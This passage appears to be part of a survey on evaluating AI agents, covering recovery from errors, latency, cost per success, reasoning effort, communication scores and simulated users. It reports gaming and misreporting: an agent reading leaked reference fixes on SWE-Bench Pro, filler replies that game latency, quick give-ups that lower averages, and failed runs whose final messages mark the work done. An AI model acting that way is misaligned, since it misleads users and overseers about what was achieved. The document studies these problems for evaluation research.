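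Deliberate attacks need separate tests, and even those can overstate security if they use a fixed set of attacks, because real attackers adapt.

### Straying and recovering

An agent can come close to failing under any of these conditions and still pass the task. Zhang and colleagues built GraceBench, a set of phone tasks, to measure how often agents go off course and how well they recover. They mapped each app as a network of screens connected by actions and marked the routes that lead to each task's goal. AI evaluators then used a screen recording to help place each step of an attempt on this map, and people checked a sample of the placements.

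The deviation rate is the share of an agent's actions that leave the marked routes. Recovery ability is the average score across the agent's deviations, where a deviation scores 1/n if the agent returns after n steps and 0 if it never returns. An agent that deviates three times, returning after one step the first time, after two steps the second time and never the third time, has a recovery ability of (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

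Of the 1,294 successful attempts, 663 (51 percent) contained a deviation or a loop, in which the agent repeated actions without making progress. In a comparison of similar attempts, agents that returned from a deviation within three steps completed 26 percent of the tasks, versus 13 percent for those that didn't. This may be partly because smaller mistakes are easier to undo.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate and the lowest recovery ability. With detailed instructions, it completed 64 percent of tasks and had a recovery ability of 0.45. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model built for operating apps, completed only 17 percent but had a recovery ability of 0.66. Recovery ability is measured only where each agent strayed, so these scores do not establish that the small model is better at correcting the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol had a deviation rate of 12 percent, compared with 33 percent for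 GUI-Owl, and may have strayed mostly at difficult points.

An agent with a higher recovery rate can still end up lost more often. One that strays 20 times and returns 16 times has a recovery rate of 80 percent but ends up lost four times, while one that strays twice and returns once has a rate of 50 percent but ends up lost only once. To compare their ability to recover, an evaluator would have to start both agents from the same wrong screens and count how often each returns.

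## Latency and cost as measures of efficiency

To measure an agent's speed and cost, an evaluator has to choose what to time, which attempts to include and how to treat failures. These choices can reverse a comparison between agents, even though speed and cost look easier to measure than success because a test harness can record time and charges directly.

### What to measure

The time to first response is the first delay that matters to a user watching the screen. Time per step covers one round of the agent's loop, and total time runs from the request to the finished result. Evaluators also count steps, tokens and money spent.

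*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates a model's response time as the delay before the first token plus the time to generate the rest of the output, and counts tool-call time separately. If the first token takes 0.8 seconds and the model then writes 400 tokens at 50 per second, the response takes 8.8 seconds. An agent that needs 12 such responses and 10 tool calls of 1.5 seconds each takes about two minutes.

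Token use, model calls and latency don't always rise and fall together. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which has a reasoning effort setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. When the researchers raised this setting from low to medium, the model generated 4,125 tokens per task instead of 1,598, but the agent needed 33 model calls instead of 56, and the average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, the agent had often repeated actions that didn't work.

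### Medians, tails and the kind of work

Median latency does not show how slow the slowest attempts are, so evaluators use a tail percentile, such as the 95th, which only one attempt in 20 exceeds. In *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call on a web research benchmark took 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. If delays are independent, an agent that makes 20 such calls has a 64 percent chance that at least one will take longer than 70 seconds.

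For a voice assistant, the most useful measure is a high percentile of the time to first response in each turn, because one long silence can make a caller hang up. An agent can easily game this measure by always beginning with "Let me check that for you", which doesn't make it finish a refund any sooner. Evaluators therefore also need to measure the time to a useful answer.

For a coding agent that works overnight, it matters whether a usable patch is ready by morning and how much it cost. The time to the first word doesn't matter, because nobody is waiting for it. An agent that takes a median of four hours and always finishes within seven is better for this job than one that takes a median of one hour but needs more than ten hours for one task in ten.

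### Where the time goes

The split of run time between model and tools varies widely. *AgentLens* (2026) measured several agent frameworks and found that waiting for the model provider took about 47 to 78 percent of the run time, and tool execution about 22 to 43 percent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications.

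Desktop agents have spent most of their time on model calls. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading agents of that year on 39 tasks. In GTA1, planning took 75 percent of the time and judging the proposed plans another 23 percent. In Agent S2, planning took 53 percent and reflecting on the previous action 34 percent. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions accounted for less than 4 percent in both. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a longer history at each step. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took 12 minutes. These times are out of date. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90 seconds a task on the 50 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected from the same benchmark.

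Only some of the total time belongs to the agent:

| Part of total time | What the agent determines | What others determine |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference | number of calls, length of the history and output | the provider's hardware, load and queues |
| Tool execution | which tools it calls, how often, and whether at once | speed of the database, website or program |
| Waiting | pauses it requests | rate limits, pauses built into the harness |
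| Retries | when and how often it tries again | how often services fail |
| Human approval | how often it asks, and how clearly | how soon somebody answers |

Latency benchmarks usually leave out the time an agent spends waiting for human approval, although this can exceed all other delays combined. In the production records that Chang and colleagues studied, sessions sat idle for minutes to hours between steps. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and asks for approval three times, with a 20-minute wait each time. Doubling the agent's speed would save five minutes, while combining the three requests into one would save 40.

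Test conditions can distort the other parts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of attempts in parallel, and they warn that the resulting rate-limit errors could make their latency data unrepresentative of normal use. Desktop harnesses often pause for two seconds after every action, which adds 80 seconds to a task with 40 actions. Aggarwal and colleagues removed this kind of delay for GPT-6 Astra and cut the environment's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But total time rose from 90 to 99 seconds, because the agent received screenshots before the programs had finished responding and had to wait or look again. Evaluators therefore can't predict how long a task would take without the delay by subtracting the delay from the total time.

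### Quick failures and missing attempts

An average over only successful attempts leaves out the time and money spent on failures, which is often the larger share. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. It reports the costs of completed and failed runs separately.

Averaging over all attempts has the opposite problem, because an agent can lower its average by giving up quickly. Suppose one agent solves half of its tasks in four minutes each and abandons the rest after ten seconds. Another solves the same half just as quickly and the other, harder half in eight minutes each. The first agent averages about two minutes per task and the second averages six, so the second looks almost three times slower even though it solved twice as many tasks.

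Timeouts hide how long the slowest attempts would have taken. If the harness stops attempts at ten minutes and records their latency as ten minutes, the average is too low by an unknown amount, and dropping those attempts lowers it further. The median is still correct if fewer than half of the attempts reach the limit. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both solved prevents an agent from appearing faster because it gives up early, but it also excludes the hard tasks on which the agents may differ most.

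### Expected time to a success

If somebody notices each failure and starts again, success and speed combine into one figure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, so the expected time to a success is

T = t_success + ((1 − p) / p) × t_fail

where t_success and t_fail are the average durations of successful and failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time and takes two minutes per attempt needs four minutes on average. One that succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes three minutes needs only about 3.3.

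The formula is equivalent to dividing the average time over all attempts by the success rate. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, at low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 74 seconds and scored 61.8 percent, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds and scored 90.8 percent. If we treat these scores as success rates, although they include some partial credit, the formula gives about 120 seconds for Luna and 99 for Astra.

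Noticing a failure also takes time. If a person needs five minutes to check each attempt, the faster agent in the first example needs 14 minutes on average and the slower one 8.9. If failures go unnoticed, nobody retries and the formula no longer applies. The faster agent delivers a result after two minutes, but half of its results are wrong. If each wrong result takes D minutes to fix, the average is 2 + 0.5D minutes for the faster agent and 3 + 0.1D for the slower one. The slower agent therefore takes less time on average when a fix takes more than two and a half minutes.

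Retrying also takes longer than the formula predicts if some tasks are harder than others. An agent with an average success rate of 50 percent might have a 90 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the rest. At two minutes per attempt, retrying until it succeeds takes about 11 minutes per task on average, instead of the predicted four. The agent mostly completes the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones.

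Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, measured this effect using recorded runs of a GPT-5 coding agent that attempted each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times. One attempt completed 59.7 percent of tasks. Four attempts completed 70 percent, compared with the 97 percent expected if all tasks had been equally hard. The average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with four. Each additional task completed on the second attempt cost about $3, and each one completed on the fourth cost about $10.

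Huang assumes the agent stops as soon as the benchmark's tests pass, but a company may not have such tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling a retry "oracle-assisted" if only the evaluator knows that the earlier answer was wrong, because the deployed agent would need extra resources to find that out.

### Cost per success and the accuracy-cost frontier

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that it should be the final measure of efficiency. It is a better measure than price per token, since a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them. However, it can favor an agent that fails too often.

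*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for four agents. The most accurate solved 76.7 percent of tasks at $0.68 per success, and the least accurate solved 65.7 percent at $0.16. For every 100 tasks, the most accurate agent costs about $42 more and solves 11 more. The extra cost is justified if a solved task is worth more than $3.80 to the company, even before counting any harm from failures, and most bug fixes are worth far more than that.

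An accuracy-cost frontier keeps the two quantities separate. The evaluator plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A buyer then picks from the marked agents according to budget and needs.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made the approach prominent in agent evaluation. The paper compared elaborate coding agents with simple strategies on 164 short programming problems. One strategy called GPT-4 again, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50 percent more than this strategy, and a third cost more than 50 times as much. Without the cost figures, researchers could have credited the agents' complex designs with gains that plain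 retries also produce.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars for buyers, who have to pay the current price, but not for researchers comparing models, because prices change for reasons unrelated to the technology. The price of OpenAI's o3, for instance, fell by 80 percent after its release.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of nine benchmarks. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

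Newer figures from Aggarwal and colleagues add time as a third measure:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 s | $0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |
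| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |

With only 50 tasks, each is worth two points, so the top five scores are practically equal. The differences in time and cost are much larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the score of Claude Opus 5 at high effort for a sixth of the price. But this result didn't hold on the longer, harder tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 35 percent at low effort and 60 percent at medium, while GPT-6 Astra reached 75 percent at high effort for $7.39 per task.

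### Whether more reasoning pays

The best-known finding against using more reasoning effort comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.), which compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Even if each comparison were a coin toss, a count of 21 or more would occur about one time in five. The result is good evidence that more effort did not reliably help the four models tested, but weak evidence that it hurt them.

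Later models have mostly scored higher at higher effort settings, though the gains vary widely. On the professional tasks in *OccuBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7 percent without reasoning to 82.2 percent at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than four points between low and maximum effort. On the financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.9 at low effort and 90.1 at maximum. When scores do not improve, the tasks may just be too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels, yet on one task the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

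*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models task by task. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. Such reversals were about as common as expected by chance, so they don't prove that extra reasoning caused the failures.

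The rise in cost with reasoning effort is clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off could also be expensive. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

Some of the apparent benefit came from leaked answers. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra high effort. Its solve rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3 percent to 59.1 percent after Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access.

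Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and switching to the highest only after a check finds that the attempt failed. This strategy matched or beat constant high effort for every model and benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because only the combined strategy gets a second attempt. The strategy also needs a reliable check. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, it cut the cost by 4.8 percent, or by 19.5 percent when the user's waiting time was valued at $33.54 an hour. That hourly rate makes sense when a person sits and waits for the result, but not when the job runs overnight.

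### Counting unnecessary steps

Slow servers don't affect step counts, but the evaluator needs to know how many steps a task requires. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of 369 desktop tasks. To calculate their efficiency score, they divide this number by the agent's step count for each success, count each failure as zero, and average the results. They then multiply this average by 1 minus the average share of the step limit used in failed tasks.

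The best agent succeeded on 41.4 percent of tasks but had an efficiency score of only 15.6 percent, or 9.6 percent when several human actions could count as one step. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But these figures are the success rate divided by each efficiency score, so they also include the penalty for slow failures. An agent that matched the human on every success would score zero if every failure used up the step limit. The penalty also depends on the limit. An agent that gives up after 30 steps on average keeps 40 percent of its score with a limit of 50 steps and 70 percent with a limit of 100.

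In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead judge what each call contributes. For each of 191 tasks, such as auditing an expense claim, people mapped the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need. A call is effective if it is the first to obtain one of these items or if it prepares for a call that does. The effective interaction rate is the share of effective calls in an attempt, averaged over successful attempts. On one task that both models solved, two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three calls brought new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 15.

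The table shows five of the 27 models on the 43 tasks that require a strategy.

| Model | Tasks solved | Effective interaction rate | Calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 2.46 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
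| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 | 1.30 million |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of tasks, but Kimi used more than five times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a higher effective interaction rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but solved far fewer tasks. The rate covers only successful attempts, so succeeding mainly on easier tasks may have raised Sonnet's rate. The call and token counts are averages over all attempts.

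An agent can make more calls and still use fewer tokens. On the 148 routine tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 18.6 calls to GPT-6 Astra's 14.7 but used about a third fewer tokens. It issued more calls at once, so it processed its history less often.

The effective interaction rate can also penalize caution, because an agent gets no credit for obtaining the same fact again. If the airline agent had reopened the booking before paying the refund, that call would probably have counted as redundant.

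## Whether communication scores show that an agent communicates well

An agent can save time by asking the customer fewer questions, but then it has to guess more often. Speed and cost figures don't show whether a question was worth asking, so evaluators need a separate measure of communication.

What counts as good communication depends on the recipient. An agent that talks to a person has to ask for missing information, convey the right facts, report truthfully what it did and avoid wasting their time. An agent that works with other agents has to tell them what they need to know and coordinate its actions with theirs. A long message takes a person's time and attention but only uses another agent's tokens, so a single score can hardly measure both kinds of communication.

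### Four kinds of measure

Satisfaction ratings come from people surveyed after the conversation or from a simulated user, while message quality ratings come from an LLM judge. Both ratings are opinions about the messages, and they can be favorable even if the messages achieved nothing.

Counts of messages or tokens don't depend on opinion. *MASBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents that each see only part of the situation, measures communication cost as the number of tokens in messages between agents, and communication efficiency as the performance score per 1,000 of those tokens. A team that scores 40 with 500 tokens has an efficiency of 80. A team that scores 90 with 2,000 tokens has an efficiency of only 45, even though most users would prefer it.

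The fourth method compares success with and without the communication channel. Suppose two agents each see one person's calendar, and they find a time that suits both people on 30 percent of tasks without messages and 75 percent with them. The messages raise the success rate by 45 percentage points. This method comes closest to measuring effectiveness, because polite filler doesn't raise the success rate, but a crucial fact does, however short the message.

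The difference in task success with and without the communication channel doesn't show which messages helped. It would be zero for two agents that already had all the information, however well they wrote. It also excludes any harm that the task's success conditions don't cover, such as a false statement to a customer. With human users, an evaluator can't remove the channel without removing the request. The closest alternative is to give the agent everything it would otherwise have to get from the user.

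### Asking for missing information

The function-calling leaderboard BFCL includes conversations designed to test whether an agent asks when it should, but it never scores the question. Two of its four multi-turn categories withhold something the agent needs on one turn, either a value from the user's request or a tool. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that, under BFCL's definition of the task, the agent should then ask for what is missing and call no tool. The reference answer for that turn is empty, so the scorer has nothing to compare and skips the turn. BFCL's developers once had a check for this but removed it after eight days.

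Suppose a user asks the agent to buy shares without naming the company. The agent can ask which company, or it can guess and place an order. BFCL doesn't reward the question or immediately penalize the guess, although a wrong order may cause a mismatch when BFCL later compares the final state. The simulated user follows a fixed script and supplies the name on the next turn whatever the agent does. If the agent then asks for confirmation before it buys, it gets no answer and fails the task, because the reference answer has a tool call on that turn.

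Each of these tasks has a matching version in which no information is missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to measure how often an agent attempted the requested change when it had the information and how often it held back when it didn't. The average of the two rates is the agent's decision accuracy. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 50 percent.

| Model | Official score on tasks with something missing | Acts when information is complete | Holds back when information is missing | Decision accuracy |
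|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 made the most accurate decisions of the seven models but ranked sixth on the official score. Its lead in accuracy is small and could be due to chance. The more important finding is that the official score has little to do with the main decision in these tasks.

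Liu and Han's experiment with the prompt supports this. They added a line that told GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions. The model then acted more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have, so its decision accuracy barely changed, but its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. A line that told Gemma-4-31B to ask before guessing improved its decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. GPT-5.4's gain comes only partly from asking less, because the added line also told it not to refuse and to keep working. In about 55 percent of the tasks it passed only with the added line, it had stopped too early on a later turn without it.

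Decision accuracy doesn't measure how good an agent's questions are. An LLM judge found that agents asked for the missing information or reported the missing tool in 86.5 percent of the replies in which they held back. In another 5 percent, they wrote as if they had done the work or already knew the missing value.

ThinkingBox rewards agents indirectly for asking questions. Its opening requests can leave out facts, and the simulated user is supposed to reveal them only if the agent asks. An agent that guesses wrong leaves the database in the wrong state and fails. However, an agent that asks for the same detail three times can still pass.

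### What the agent tells the user

τ²-bench measures whether the agent conveyed the essential information, such as a flight time or a policy, on its airline and retail tasks. As the earlier refund example showed, this check can find the right figure inside a false sentence. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the grader looks only at the final state, so nothing the agent says counts directly.

Most of ThinkingBox is similar. Only 30 of its 507 tasks check the agent's final response. Half of these are travel tasks and half are internal IT support tasks at a bank, and the checks cover matters such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification secret. On the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the right change and then tells the user something false about it still passes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that using LLM-judged rubrics on every task would make the verdicts less consistent.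 Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring completed work, but a high ThinkingBox score is therefore not evidence of honest or clear reporting.

When agents fail, their final messages also give users little warning. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models and found that in 85 percent, the final message marked the work as done and asked no question. Some of these messages may have admitted that the agent couldn't do what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents falsely claimed success.

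To measure false reports, an evaluator would have to compare the agent's statements with the log and the database. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. One tells the customer that everything worked in 18 of its 20 failures, and the other does so in only three. When a task fails, the second agent's customers can usually seek help at once. The evaluator should also count successes that the agent reports as failures, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never claiming success.

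### Pleasing the user or informing her

Honest reporting can lower customer satisfaction. The airline customer will probably give a better rating to an agent that promises her $80 than to one that admits it sent the money to her employer's card. A customer may also be unhappy when the agent correctly refuses a refund. Training an agent to raise its satisfaction ratings may therefore teach it to reassure customers when it should correct a mistake or refuse a request.

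Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared people's ratings with the automatic checks of a benchmark, τ-bench. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 of its tasks, with an agent based on GPT-5.2. After each conversation, participants rated the agent and said whether it had completed the task. Participants considered 70.6 percent of the attempts that failed the benchmark's check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the attempt had passed or failed.

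Some participants may have believed an agent that had made the wrong change, so the disagreement doesn't show that they were usually right. But this version of τ-bench also has faulty answer keys, and a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a completed request from a proper refusal. The results do show that customer satisfaction and a database check are poor substitutes for each other.

LLM judges are not a good substitute for the participants either. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much too favorably, especially on how human the agent seemed, where its ratings exceeded the participants' by more than half the scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. It rated task success slightly more strictly than the participants did.

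A judge may also favor long or fluent messages because they look thorough. To test for this, an evaluator can give the judge two replies with the same facts, one twice as long as the other, and check that their scores are similar. The evaluator can then give it two equally fluent replies, one with a wrong amount, and check that their scores are very different. This second test is fair only if the judge has the payment record. Im's experiment showed that judges can pass forbidden actions even with good evidence.

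The effort an agent requires of the user needs a separate measure. Zhou and colleagues asked participants about the number of questions and how hard they were to answer. Counting turns can't replace this, because one message that asks for five account numbers may take more effort to answer than five simple questions. If the user has to do something, such as change a phone setting, the evaluator can also measure whether the agent's instructions worked. In AgentWorld, Agarwal and colleagues split such a handoff into four steps: the agent instructs, the user acts, the user confirms, and the agent verifies the result. They record how clear the instruction was, how long the handoff took and whether it succeeded, and they distinguish failures caused by unclear instructions from those where the user did nothing.

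### Simulated users and real people

Most of these scores come from conversations with simulated users. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models they tested as simulated users than it did with people.

The simulated users were easier to deal with than people. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. Forty-nine percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulated users also tended to supply their details at the start and rarely complained about mistakes. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people or users than they did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions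 poorly. A prompt based on the study's findings made some behavior more realistic but lowered overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The simulated user can make an agent look worse as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks, with both simulated users and people. The researchers picked three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0 to 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2 percent. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the participants on the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, but with only 39 percent on the tasks at the 60 percent level.

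The selection of tasks explains part of the first error. The researchers assigned the levels after five runs, and an agent with a 20 percent chance of success fails all five about a third of the time. Some of the tasks at the bottom level were probably easier than they looked.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. If a leaderboard lets developers choose the simulated user, its rankings could therefore reflect that choice.

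An average score can also hide which people an agent serves badly. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so testing with simulated users would have hidden some of the problem. A user's personality may matter too. In one AgentWorld test, the pass rate on the same task was 50 percent with one simulated personality and 100 percent with another, but the test spread 19 simulations over five tasks, so that difference may come from a single attempt.

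### What the ThinkingBox audit found

Simulated users can also invent facts. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 follow-up messages from ThinkingBox's simulated user, which runs on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 independently checked each message for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could affect the task, then debated their disagreements. They flagged 6.3 percent of the messages.

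Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages without knowing which were which. Neither found a problem in the unflagged messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged messages and the other only 30. This suggests that about 3 percent of all messages were flagged correctly. The share with real problems could be several points higher, because up to 6 percent of unflagged messages could have problems even though the reviewers found none in a sample of 60.

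The share of flagged messages varied widely by agent. It was 0.4 percent in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B, 1.7 percent with Claude Opus 5, 10.4 percent with GPT-5.4 and 23.9 percent with GPT-5.2. The sample's reviewers didn't validate the rates for individual agents, so these differences are uncertain. If they are real, some agents faced less reliable simulated users than others, possibly because some agents ask for details the simulated user doesn't have, which can lead it to make them up.

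The audit covers only whether the simulated user's messages fit the facts. ThinkingBox's simulated user is designed to be cooperative, never changes its goal and doesn't deliberately misremember anything, so it can be much easier to serve than a real customer even if all its messages are accurate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

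### Acting alone and guiding a user

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent controls the phone company's systems and the simulated customer controls the phone. If airplane mode is on, the agent has to tell the customer to turn it off. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with one in which the agent works alone and controls the phone too.

GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it worked alone, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination. But the agent working alone also received a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as success. The customer may not have provided all of this, so part of the drop could come from the agent having less information at the start.

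In a third arrangement, the agent received a list of the actions that would solve the problem, but the customer still had to carry out some of them. This raised success, especially for o4-mini, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty. Agents that had to guide a customer almost always failed on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of working alone shrank on these tasks, which suggests long tasks are hard for reasons other than communication.

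The comparison is still more informative than a rating of the messages, because an instruction helps only if it leads the customer to do the right thing. The simulated customer is also more reliable in telecom than in the other τ²-bench domains. Reviewers found that it made errors in 16 percent of telecom conversations, compared with 40 percent in retail and 47 percent in airline conversations. The phone limits what the customer can do, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes.

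The simulated customer's obedience may also make the agent's job too easy. Barres and colleagues note that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, who may not know what airplane mode is. They gave some customers a description, such as a retired librarian who uses her phone only for simple things, and agents did worse with her than with a more experienced user. But agents did no better with customers who had no description than with the librarian, so the descriptions may not have reflected expertise well. In the benchmark *MM-tau-p²* (2026), users can also correct the agent or add new requirements during the conversation. The models in the τ²-bench comparison date from early 2025, so the size of the drop is out of date.

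### Messages between agents

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to score communication between agents. The judge receives the task, a description of each agent and the combined messages, and rates the communication on a five-point scale. A team that exchanges no messages gets 0. The judge also rates planning. *MultiAgentBench* averages the two ratings to get a coordination score, then multiplies it by 20.

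Here are the results for five models on two of the six kinds of task:

| Model | Minecraft: task score | Minecraft: coordination | Coding: task score | Coding: coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.60 | 61.50 | 65.10 | 66.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 75.00 | 62.10 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 54.40 | 59.90 | 67.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.15 | 69.00 | 56.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.05 | 63.60 | 55.50 | 76.20 |

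In Zhu, Du and colleagues' tests, agents built structures together in Minecraft, and the team with the best coordination score built almost nothing. In coding, ranking the models by coordination score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by task score. They nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator of success because, they say, the same model leads on both scores in three kinds of task. Their published figures show this in only two of the six kinds, and chance alone would produce two or more such matches about a third of the time.

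In the full rankings, the rank correlation between coordination and task score ranges from about −0.1 to −1 in the four kinds of task where the agents share a goal. In the two competitive kinds, it is 0.3 for bargaining and 0.9 for the deception game Werewolf. Any one of these correlations could be luck, because the rankings cover only five models, and all five are old. Still, the results give no reason to use the coordination score to predict joint success on cooperative tasks. They also don't isolate communication, because half of the coordination score is for planning.

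*TeamGym* (2026) tests the value of messages more directly. It gives the transcripts of different teams to the same decision-maker, based on GPT-5.5, which then answers the question. Only the transcripts differ, so any improvement in the answers must come from the messages. For agents working on financial questions, training more than doubled the share of needed information that appeared in their messages, by one measure. The decision-maker then did better on one set of questions but not on the other. Passing on more of the right facts therefore does not guarantee a better decision, perhaps because the decision-maker still has to find them among the rest.

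### Failures between agents

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, classifies failures in teams of agents instead of scoring the teams. It draws on 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to track, interpret or respond to what others know, do or intend.

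This group includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, restarting a conversation and losing its context, and failing to ask for clarification. *LumiMAS* (2025) also lists a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which isn't necessarily a communication problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a prevalence of 32.3 percent for misalignment between agents, but only 6.8 percent for failing to ask for clarification, 1.9 percent for ignoring input and 0.8 percent for withholding information. A developer who read the 32.3 percent as the share of communication failures would overestimate them considerably.

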